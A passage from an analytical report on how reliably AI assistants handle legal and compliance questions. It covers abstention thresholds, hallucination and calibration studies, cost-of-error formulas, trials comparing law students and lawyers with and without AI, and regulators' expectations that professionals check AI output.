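Moon (2026) raises a serious objection to this remedy in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*: a model may decline more often without responding to the threshold at all. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

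One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their chance of being right. Moon therefore gave them that probability and asked only whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models scored 0.037. They were also sometimes inconsistent, declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one.

These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the four larger models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the threshold. The argument about incentives also still holds, since it concerns how developers choose models rather than whether a model applies a threshold given in its prompt. However, a company that tells its assistant to "answer only if you are 90% sure" may see more refusals and wrongly conclude that the assistant is applying the 90% threshold. The company can check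 by changing the number and seeing whether the refusals change.

A company can also leave the decision to software outside the model, which withholds any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this approach with three methods that train a model to abstain. They trained three open models purely for accuracy and used a separate program to estimate confidence from the models' internal calculations. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this approach had an average error rate between 1.5 and 9.4 percentage points lower than the others. The tests used general factual questions, not legal ones. With an outside threshold, a company can also require more confidence for questions about reporting duties than for routine ones, without any retraining.

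### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The rates below come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

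| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

All four are leading models, so the large differences suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and not just on how capable it is.

According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% in spring 2026 and a record accuracy of 57%. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore answer 57 correctly, answer about 37 wrongly and decline about 6. The 86% is the share of the 43 questions it didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Of all the answers it gave, about 39% would be wrong.

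A low hallucination rate is also not enough to show good judgement. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, a system can reduce its hallucinations by withholding answers at random, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A buyer should look at accuracy as well. The rates also cover the whole test rather than law specifically, and recalling a fact is a different task from noticing that a contract has no renewal clause.

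### What a wrong answer costs

How sure an assistant should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a human review costs one unit and always finds the right answer, while a wrong answer from the assistant costs *k* units. If the assistant's answer has a probability *p* of being right, declining costs 1 and answering costs (1 − *p*)*k* on average. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*k* < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*k*.

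If a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as a review, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/*k*. This threshold is 80% for *k* = 5, 90% for *k* = 10 and 99% for *k* = 100. Moon credits this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. The rule is equivalent to the scoring proposed by Kalai and colleagues with a penalty of *k* − 1 points for a wrong answer. If reviewers also make mistakes, the threshold falls by their error rate. With *k* = 10 and reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, it would be 85%.

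The value of *k* varies from question to question. If a review costs £150 and a missed renewal commits the buyer to £30,000 of unwanted supplies, *k* is 200 and the threshold is 99.5%. Few companies could confirm that an assistant is that reliable, because even 600 checked answers without an error would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.5%. For questions like this, it makes sense to have a person read the clause every time.

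The rule works only if the confidence figures are calibrated. Suppose *k* is 10, so the threshold is 90%, and an assistant answers 100 questions. It states 99% confidence in 40 answers, of which 39 are right. It states 95% in another 30, of which 24 are right, and 80% in the last 30, of which 15 are right.

| Policy | Wrong answers used | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every answer | 22 | 0 | 220 |
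| Review every question | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Use answers with stated confidence above 90% | 7 | 30 | 100 |
| Use answers from groups that are over 90% accurate | 1 | 60 | 70 |

Relying on the stated confidence costs the company as much as reviewing everything, because answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time. The company could fix this by checking a sample of answers and raising its threshold to, say, 97%, because answers with higher stated confidence are still right more often.

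### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested whether models decline when none of the legal authorities they are given is the right one. The test uses 5,314 items from CaseHOLD, a larger collection of excerpts from US court opinions. In each excerpt, a court cites an earlier case and summarises its holding, the point of law that the case decided. The model sees the excerpt without the summary and has to pick the holding the court gave from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 randomly chosen items replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

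Six of the models were ordinary generative models. The other four were decision models, which give probabilities instead of text. The table covers seven of the ten.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
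| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |

When no option was right, the generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of items. Jev did so least often, in 30%, but it also declined more than a quarter of the items that had a right answer. When the right holding was present, Jev chose a wrong one more often than Gemini did, so its caution is less valuable than it looks. The published rates imply that Jev and Gemini each cited a wrong holding in 18% to 19% of all items, and that Jev unnecessarily declined about six times as many questions as Gemini.

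An advantage of decision models is that users can adjust how cautious they are by setting a threshold on the probability of "none". If pplx-decider declined needlessly as often as Gemini, it would recognise 57.7% of the items with no correct holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. This difference is small given that pplx-decider costs about 1/55 as much to run.

In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When none of the holdings was right, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. An average confidence of 0.91, taken literally, would pass the threshold for *k* = 10, even though all of these picks were wrong.

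Even so, the figures were useful. When Demir treated any answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 as a refusal, wrong picks fell to about the level a decision model could achieve by vetoing doubtful answers. This is possible because many wrong picks can fall below 0.90 even if their average confidence is slightly above it. The 0.90 cut-off happened to work for this model and task. It does not mean a 90% chance of being right, and a company would need checked answers to find its own cut-off.

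Demir also tried using one model to check another. On the 3,720 items in this comparison, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option cut this to 9.4% and added about 1% to computing costs. But the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Demir's scoring rule helps show when this trade is worthwhile. It adds a penalty of *k* for each wrong citation and 1 for each unnecessary review. If *k* is 5, the total penalty for 100 items is 95 with Gemini alone and about 60 with the check. Sending everything to a person would give a total of about 69, because 69% of the items had a right holding and so count as unnecessary reviews. The check is the best of these three options at *k* = 5, but above roughly *k* = 6 it would be better to have people review everything.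 Stricter combinations do better at high values of *k*. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the items to review and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research.

For firms that must run models on their own hardware, Demir also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Training took about 90 minutes on one graphics card. The model's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 63.8%, almost the same as Jev's, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025. It also learned from Jev to decline too often, and declined 24.6% of the items that had a right answer.

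These results are about US case law, not contracts or regulations. Most of the generative models were cheap, and all ran with little or no reasoning, so a firm's main assistant might do better. The test also deliberately left the right holding out of 31% of items, and the share in real research is unknown. If the right holding were missing less often, Jev's unnecessary refusals would matter more and its caution would help less often.

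### Facts that contradict each other

An assistant may also need to decline when the user's facts are incomplete or contradictory. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested this with 91 short cases on US federal income tax. They made 78 unsolvable cases by removing a necessary figure, such as the taxpayer's income, and another 108 by inserting a contradiction. In one, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately in the same year. The models had to return the tax due, or "null" if the facts did not determine it.

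GPT-5 mini correctly calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 in the original case and declined to answer when her income was missing. When her filing status was contradictory, it returned $6,621 again. The four models that were accurate on the original cases gave the original answer in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases. A missing income leaves a gap in the calculation, but a model given two contradictory facts can pick one and finish calculating.

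Sadowski and Chudziak then added a separate request to the same model, asking only whether the facts were complete and consistent. If the model reported a contradiction, the software discarded the calculated answer.

| Model | Declined when a fact was missing | Declined when facts conflicted | Same, with the extra check | Accuracy lost on sound cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 |
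| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27.4% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.8% | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0.0 |

One extra request produces a large improvement. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no right answers, but this means little because they solved only 30% and 18% of the original cases and had few to lose. Running the calculation three times and declining if the results differed was much less effective for the four accurate models, catching only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. This fits the finding on contract questions that a model can repeat the same wrong answer many times.

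The check works only because the software ignores its warnings about missing facts. On the original cases, which were solvable, the models reported a missing fact 80% of the time, often because the description left out something like the taxpayer's age. A company that also declined to answer on that warning would lose most of its good answers. The four accurate models noticed 95% to 97% of contradictions about filing status, but only 30% to 59% of the subtler ones about dependants. Some of the dependant cases were not true contradictions, since a child counts as a dependant only if certain conditions are met.

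The cases were short, and each contradiction was a single sentence that directly conflicted with another. In a supplier's file, a signed notice might conflict with an email sent two months later, which would be harder to spot. Stronger reasoning may not solve the problem. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Sadowski and Chudziak report that it found training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. The four accurate models in the tax study were also the ones that reasoned step by step.

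### Limiting the error rate among answers

A company may want a firm limit on errors, for example that no more than 10% of the answers its staff see are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a statistical method for setting such a limit. The company first runs its assistant on a sample of questions and has someone mark each answer right or wrong. It also gives each answer an uncertainty score, for example by asking the question ten times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning.

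The company then considers several possible cut-offs for the score. For each one, it counts the answers that would pass (*n*) and how many of those are wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the method calculates an upper bound on the true rate. The simpler of two formulas is

upper bound = wrong answers ÷ *n* + √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2*n*),

where γ is the accepted chance that the true rate is above the bound. The company chooses the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound within its limit. If no cut-off qualifies, the assistant is not reliable enough for that limit, or the sample is too small to show that it is.

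Suppose 200 answers pass a cut-off and 8 of them are wrong, an error rate of 4%. With γ at 5%, the first formula gives a bound of 12.7%, above the 10% limit. The second formula, which uses the exact probabilities for counts of right and wrong answers, gives a bound of about 7%. If the company is choosing among ten cut-offs, it must divide the 5% by ten, because each additional cut-off is another chance to meet the limit by luck. The exact bound then rises to about 9%, still within the limit.

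The method does not need calibrated confidence because it uses the score only to rank answers, and errors in the sample that the model repeats confidently are counted when the cut-off is set. If the score ranks answers poorly, the assistant has to decline more questions. In a test on common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 27.1% of the time when it answered everything. With a 10% error limit and the exact formula, it answered about 61% of the questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those. With a 5% limit, it answered 39% and was wrong on 4.1% of those.

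Dong and Shinnou tested only small, older models on general questions. Their experiments also left out the correction for trying many cut-offs, so their proof does not fully apply to the results. The correction matters most when few answers pass the cut-off. For one weak model on trivia questions, the method found a cut-off for the 5% error limit in only one of 100 trials, and the error rate in that trial was 5.7%.

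Even when a company applies the method correctly, the guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same mix as the sample and the model stays the same. Changes in the law can break the first condition. Suppose a UK bank checks its assistant in December 2026 on questions about incident reporting. When the new FCA rules take effect on 18 March 2027, some answers that the reviewers marked right will become wrong. The model may give those answers just as consistently as before, in which case their uncertainty scores will not rise and the software will keep letting them through. The same problem can arise when the company adopts a new contract template, adds documents to the search collection or starts using the assistant for another country's law. A vendor's update to the model breaks the second condition.

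The guarantee also applies to the average error rate across all the answers that pass. If 90 of 100 answers are routine and 2 of those are wrong, while 8 of the 10 about a recent amendment are wrong, the overall error rate is 10%. The company could reduce this risk by setting a separate limit for amended rules, but it would need a sample of checked answers about them, which is hard to collect in the first weeks after a change. Until it has that sample, it is safer for the software to send every question about the amended rules to a person.

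## Whether people decide better with these assistants

To find out whether an assistant improves decisions, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who do the same work alone. Measuring the assistant's accuracy is not enough, because its effect also depends on whether users catch its mistakes, whether they ignore its answers, and how many mistakes they would make without it.

### Relying too much or too little

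Reliance is the extent to which a person acts on an assistant's answers without checking them. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) calls reliance appropriate when people adopt the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

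Users can rely on an assistant too much, as when a buyer believes an invented renewal clause, or too little, as when a compliance officer rejects a correct answer and reports an outage that did not need reporting. Williams proposes measuring how often users accept right answers and how often they catch wrong ones. Both rates are necessary because a user who accepts every answer gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

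Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and hospitals long before language models existed. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag. The second error is harder to prevent in legal work because, as Williams notes, a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

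Automation bias has causes other than carelessness. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes it to how people divide limited attention between tasks. If that is right, busy reviewers are probably the most likely to miss errors.

### Assistants compared with lawyers

In 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published two reports that compared legal AI products with lawyers who did not use generative AI. The first, in February, covered seven tasks, including answering questions about documents, summarising them and marking up changes to contracts. The vendors were Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. A fifth, LexisNexis, withdrew from these tasks after Vals had written the report, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Software graded each response, with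 its source hidden, against a reference answer, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* reports that AI outperformed the lawyers in four of the seven areas and that Harvey scored 94.8% on document questions. General-purpose models scored far lower on the CUAD contracts, but the questions and grading were different, so the gap does not show that Harvey reads contracts better than those models.

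The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, came out in October 2025. US law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions with reference answers. The lawyers who answered them had two weeks and could use any research tool without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing its source. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. ChatGPT and three specialist legal products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

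The lawyers may have done better than their lower average suggests. Their answers were shorter, and graders often gave them only partial credit for a correct answer that lacked some expected element. They also had fewer scores of zero than the AI products, so a company that mainly wants to avoid completely wrong answers might prefer the lawyers. The products' accuracy of about 80% counts only the questions they could answer. ChatGPT and Midpage, one of the specialist products, each failed to find the right documents for eight questions.

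Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. These figures imply an overall gap of about 21 points, but the published overall scores differ by only 5 to 9. Vals may have calculated the margins in some other way, but the overall scores are safer to quote.

Vals tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw it before publication. At least one major vendor took part in the second study and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Products that do badly are presumably more likely to be withdrawn, so the published scores probably overstate how well legal AI products perform on average. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

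Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* points out that most of the questions appear to be direct ones with a single answer. Every participant except ChatGPT did significantly worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. More importantly, both reports compare an assistant working alone with a lawyer working alone. Most firms would have a lawyer use the assistant, and the result could be better or worse than either alone.

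### Experiments with law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 127 law students completed six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as a client email, a legal memo and a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product from vLex that uses RAG. The graders did not know which assignments involved AI, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

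The table shows results from the 2025 preprint, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). The count of hallucinations without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the study.

| | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, four of six assignments | | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Reduction in time, five of six assignments | | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
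| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Both tools clearly made the students faster and improved their writing, mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except that o1-preview improved accuracy when students analysed a single document they were given. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract among the assignments. Better writing could even make a supervisor's job harder, since a wrong answer is harder to spot when it is well organised.

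vLex advertised that Vincent "hallucinates even less than human researchers". The difference was 3 hallucinations against 4, which is no evidence of anything. Each condition had about 254 assignments, so hallucinations were rare even with o1-preview. If all three conditions really had the same rate, a split as uneven as 11 to 4 between two of them would still occur about one time in eight. The counts also include only errors that the students failed to remove, so they don't show how often the tools hallucinated.

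The published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments, while the preprint reported 34% to 140%. These percentages do not measure time saved. Finishing 37% sooner raises output per hour by about 59%, so the higher figures presumably also count the improvement in quality. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the study. Both tools date from 2024, and current ones may help more.

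An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 helped law students work much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The difference between the trials suggests that the benefit grows as models improve, although the assignments also differed.

The form of the help matters too. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. The summary made no difference, and students who had both were slower than those who had only the highlighting. This is probably because highlighting takes readers straight to the text they need, while a summary is one more thing to read and check. Two of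 the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, but a vendor is unlikely to want a finding that AI summaries don't help.

In a more recent trial, reported in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 Minnesota law students summarised the law from five sources and then applied it to a client's problem. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the summary, and none used AI for the client's problem. The students who had used Gemini did better on both tasks. Everyone then had 20 minutes to revise their memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse, which raises a concern about using AI late in a piece of work.

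Part of that pattern might have appeared without AI. An unusually high grade often reflects some luck, so the memo's next grade will tend to be lower. No group revised without Gemini, so the trial can't show how much of the decline the tool caused. The researchers nonetheless advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*.

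### Checking a file against legal requirements

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to compliance work. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, a California court can grant a default judgment, but only if the company's documents meet a list of requirements. For example, the company must have sued within four years of the last payment and must prove who has owned the debt.

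The researchers built an assistant that searches the case file for evidence on each requirement. It retrieves the relevant pages, and GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables from them. Software then checks each one against the file and discards any that isn't there. Finally, GPT-4.1 uses the remaining evidence to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the passages.

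Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Students working with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and about 26% faster. The table shows accuracy on five of the seven requirements, since the other two had no defects to find.

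| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant usually did slightly better than the assistant alone, which suggests they corrected some of its errors, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant. On the last requirement, the students did worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation, so they must have rejected some correct ones or run out of time.

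Most of the improvement with the assistant was in false alarms. Based on the published rates, students working alone missed about 22 of 89 defects across the five requirements and wrongly rejected about 130 requirements that were satisfied. With the assistant, they missed about 14 defects and wrongly rejected about 70 satisfied requirements. The fall in missed defects is encouraging, but with so few defects it could be due to chance. A compliance department would probably care more about missed defects, and even students with the assistant missed about one in six.

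Worledge and colleagues also used a stricter measure of over-reliance than the simple two-by-two table. They counted accepted wrong recommendations only in cases where a student working alone had reached the right answer, because accepting one did no extra harm if the student would have been wrong anyway. By this measure, over-reliance occurred across the requirements but in few cases, and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

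The design partly solves the problem of omissions. The assistant has to give a recommendation on every requirement in a fixed list, so it can't silently skip one, as it might when answering an open question. A firm could do the same for outage reports by listing every regime that might apply and asking about each in turn, though this would still miss any duty that wasn't on the list.

None of these trials tested compliance staff, auditors or tax advisers. *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025) covers regulatory work, but it reports interviews with 24 experts about how they use language models and does not measure their decisions. Worledge and colleagues mention a test on licence compliance in which four software lawyers saved a lot of time, but that test did not measure the change in accuracy. Experienced specialists might catch more of an assistant's errors than students do. They might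 also gain less from its help, because they make fewer errors and already know where to look.

### How tone and sources affect readers

Research that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense review, including a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, suggests that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident but double-check a right answer that sounds hesitant. Tone can be a poor guide to accuracy, so these readers may miss the most confident errors. In the Indian contract-law test, checking only the answers with a confidence below 9 out of 10 would have missed all of Meta AI's errors.

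An assistant's explanations do not reliably help people make better decisions. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A quotation from clause 3 with a link to the page meets that condition because the buyer can read the clause in seconds. If the assistant instead gave a paragraph about why supply contracts usually renew, the buyer would still have to find the clause.

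Another remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the assistant's. Psychologists call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. It also removes most of the time saving, because people have to do the work first. It is therefore better suited to a question about a major outage than to sorting a thousand routine contracts.

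### When an assistant is worth using

Whether an assistant saves money depends on how long checking takes, which errors the checks catch and what the remaining errors cost. Suppose a compliance officer needs 20 minutes to answer a question alone and gets 3% of answers wrong. With an assistant, the officer gets an answer in 2 minutes, but 10% of the answers are wrong, half because of false statements and half because of omissions. Reading the cited passages takes another 5 minutes and catches four-fifths of the false statements but none of the omissions, so 6% of the answers are still wrong.

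If the officer's time costs £1 a minute, the average cost per question in pounds is the average number of minutes spent on it plus the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error.

| Method | Minutes | Errors left | Cost if an error costs £50 | If £300 | If £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 20 | 3% | £21.50 | £29 | £170 |
| Assistant, no checking | 2 | 10% | £7 | £32 | £502 |
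| Assistant, reading cited passages | 7 | 6% | £10 | £25 | £307 |
| Assistant, then full research | 22 | 3% | £23.50 | £31 | £172 |

More generally, an assistant is worth using when

*w*(*s* − *v*) > (*e* − *h*)*L*,

where *w* is the cost of a minute of the person's time, *s* the minutes saved before checking, *v* the minutes spent checking, *e* the error rate that remains after checking, *h* the person's error rate without the assistant, and *L* the cost of an error. Reading the cited passages leaves 13 minutes saved and 3 percentage points more errors, so it beats working alone if an error costs less than about £433. Below £125, checking costs more than it saves, and the officer should simply use the answer.

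These figures are invented, but the formula shows why *h* matters. People who compare an assistant with perfection set *h* to zero, which makes the assistant look worse than it is. If the officer alone were wrong 6% of the time, the assistant with checked citations would be the better choice however serious an error was, because it would save time without adding errors.

An assistant can also be worth using when it saves no time. The last row of the table assumes that the officer who does the full research learns nothing from the assistant. If the officer instead learned of a few points from the assistant's answer that the research would have missed, and the error rate fell from 3% to 2%, the cost at £5,000 per error would fall from £172 to £122, compared with £170 for the officer alone. The experiment on default judgments gives this idea some support, since students and the assistant seemed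 to make partly different errors.

Some critics doubt that AI saves much time once its output has been checked. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox" and argues that lawyers who use AI to work faster also have more need to verify its output by hand, which often makes the net benefit negligible. The argument holds for the fourth method in the table, in which the officer repeats all the research.

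Checking a passage is often much quicker than finding it, and Worledge and colleagues' results support this. Their timings include whatever checking the students chose to do. With the assistant, students took 34% less time to find the last payment date, which required searching many pages. They took only 7% less time to determine whether the file contained proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, because they already knew where to look, and that difference was not statistically significant. Even a wrong answer can sometimes speed up a search. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* asked ChatGPT for a Washington State statute and got the wrong one, but found the answer "relatively quickly" after some "babysitting".

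Both sides are therefore partly right. When the buyer asks what notice the contract requires, a link to the clause makes the answer quick to check. When the compliance officer asks whether the firm has any other reporting duty, a proper check means searching the rulebook again, which takes up most of the time saved. Anyone who skips that search saves time but risks missing a duty.

### The duty to check

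Regulators have mostly responded by reminding professionals that they remain responsible. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA, 2026) updated its supervision guidance in June after a Court of Appeal ruling on work by staff who are not authorised to do it themselves. According to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), firms need more than supervision structures on paper, and New Law Journal reports that the update also covers AI. The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

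The SRA's warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), followed on 17 August. The regulator tells solicitors that they are accountable for all their work, whether or not they used AI to prepare it. Supervisors may also breach their duties if they review work inadequately and false citations reach a court as a result. In-house solicitors should take particular care, because their employer's AI tools may not have been designed for legal work. Anyone who does not take proper account of the notice risks disciplinary action.

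The SRA sets the standard firms must meet but leaves them to decide how to meet it. It asks for "a proportionate, risk-based approach" and does not specify how much checking is enough. According to Williams, the American Bar Association similarly advises that how much to verify depends on the tool and the task, and permits less checking when earlier tests give a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

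Williams objects that professionals can't follow such advice without knowing how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how easily a reviewer would notice them. Few published figures cover how often tools fail, and almost none cover the severity of failures or how easily reviewers notice them. Courts and bar associations have responded with training, checklists and written policies, which prove that a firm followed a procedure but not that the procedure catches errors. In a Mississippi case Williams cites, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification.

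The duty is worth keeping, although the objection is fair. Making a named person responsible gives that person a reason to check, and a reviewer who looks up each citation will catch invented ones without knowing the tool's error rate. The duty protects much less against omissions.

### Reviewers without enough time

Human review can fail even when no AI is involved. At the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, research attorneys have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a default judgment case, and the files average about 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough that it should have.

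Law students without AI rejected 8 of 11 such cases in the experiment. They were new to the work, but they had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, and they knew that researchers were watching. The comparison can't show which of these explains the difference, but it suggests that a trained reviewer without time to read the file is a weak safeguard.

Nobody in the experiment used the assistant under a four-minute limit, so its effect on rushed staff is unknown. It might help them more than it helped the students, by taking them straight to passages they would otherwise never find. It might also lead them to accept its recommendations without opening the passages, in which case the court would make errors as often as the assistant does, even with a person signing off.

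Adding reviewers helps less when they rely on each other to check. If three people each caught 60% of errors independently, only about 6% of errors would get past all three. If the second and third assumed that the first had checked, as the supervisors at Pinsent Masons did, 40% would get through. In an English case from April 2026, a paralegal used AI for research, a solicitor signed a statement without checking the documents, and a director filed a legal argument that she claimed not to have reviewed. The other side's lawyer found the errors, according to Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026).

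A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding answers that contain known mistakes to their normal work, then removing any they miss before someone acts on them. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false citations, and reviewers should have their usual amount of time.
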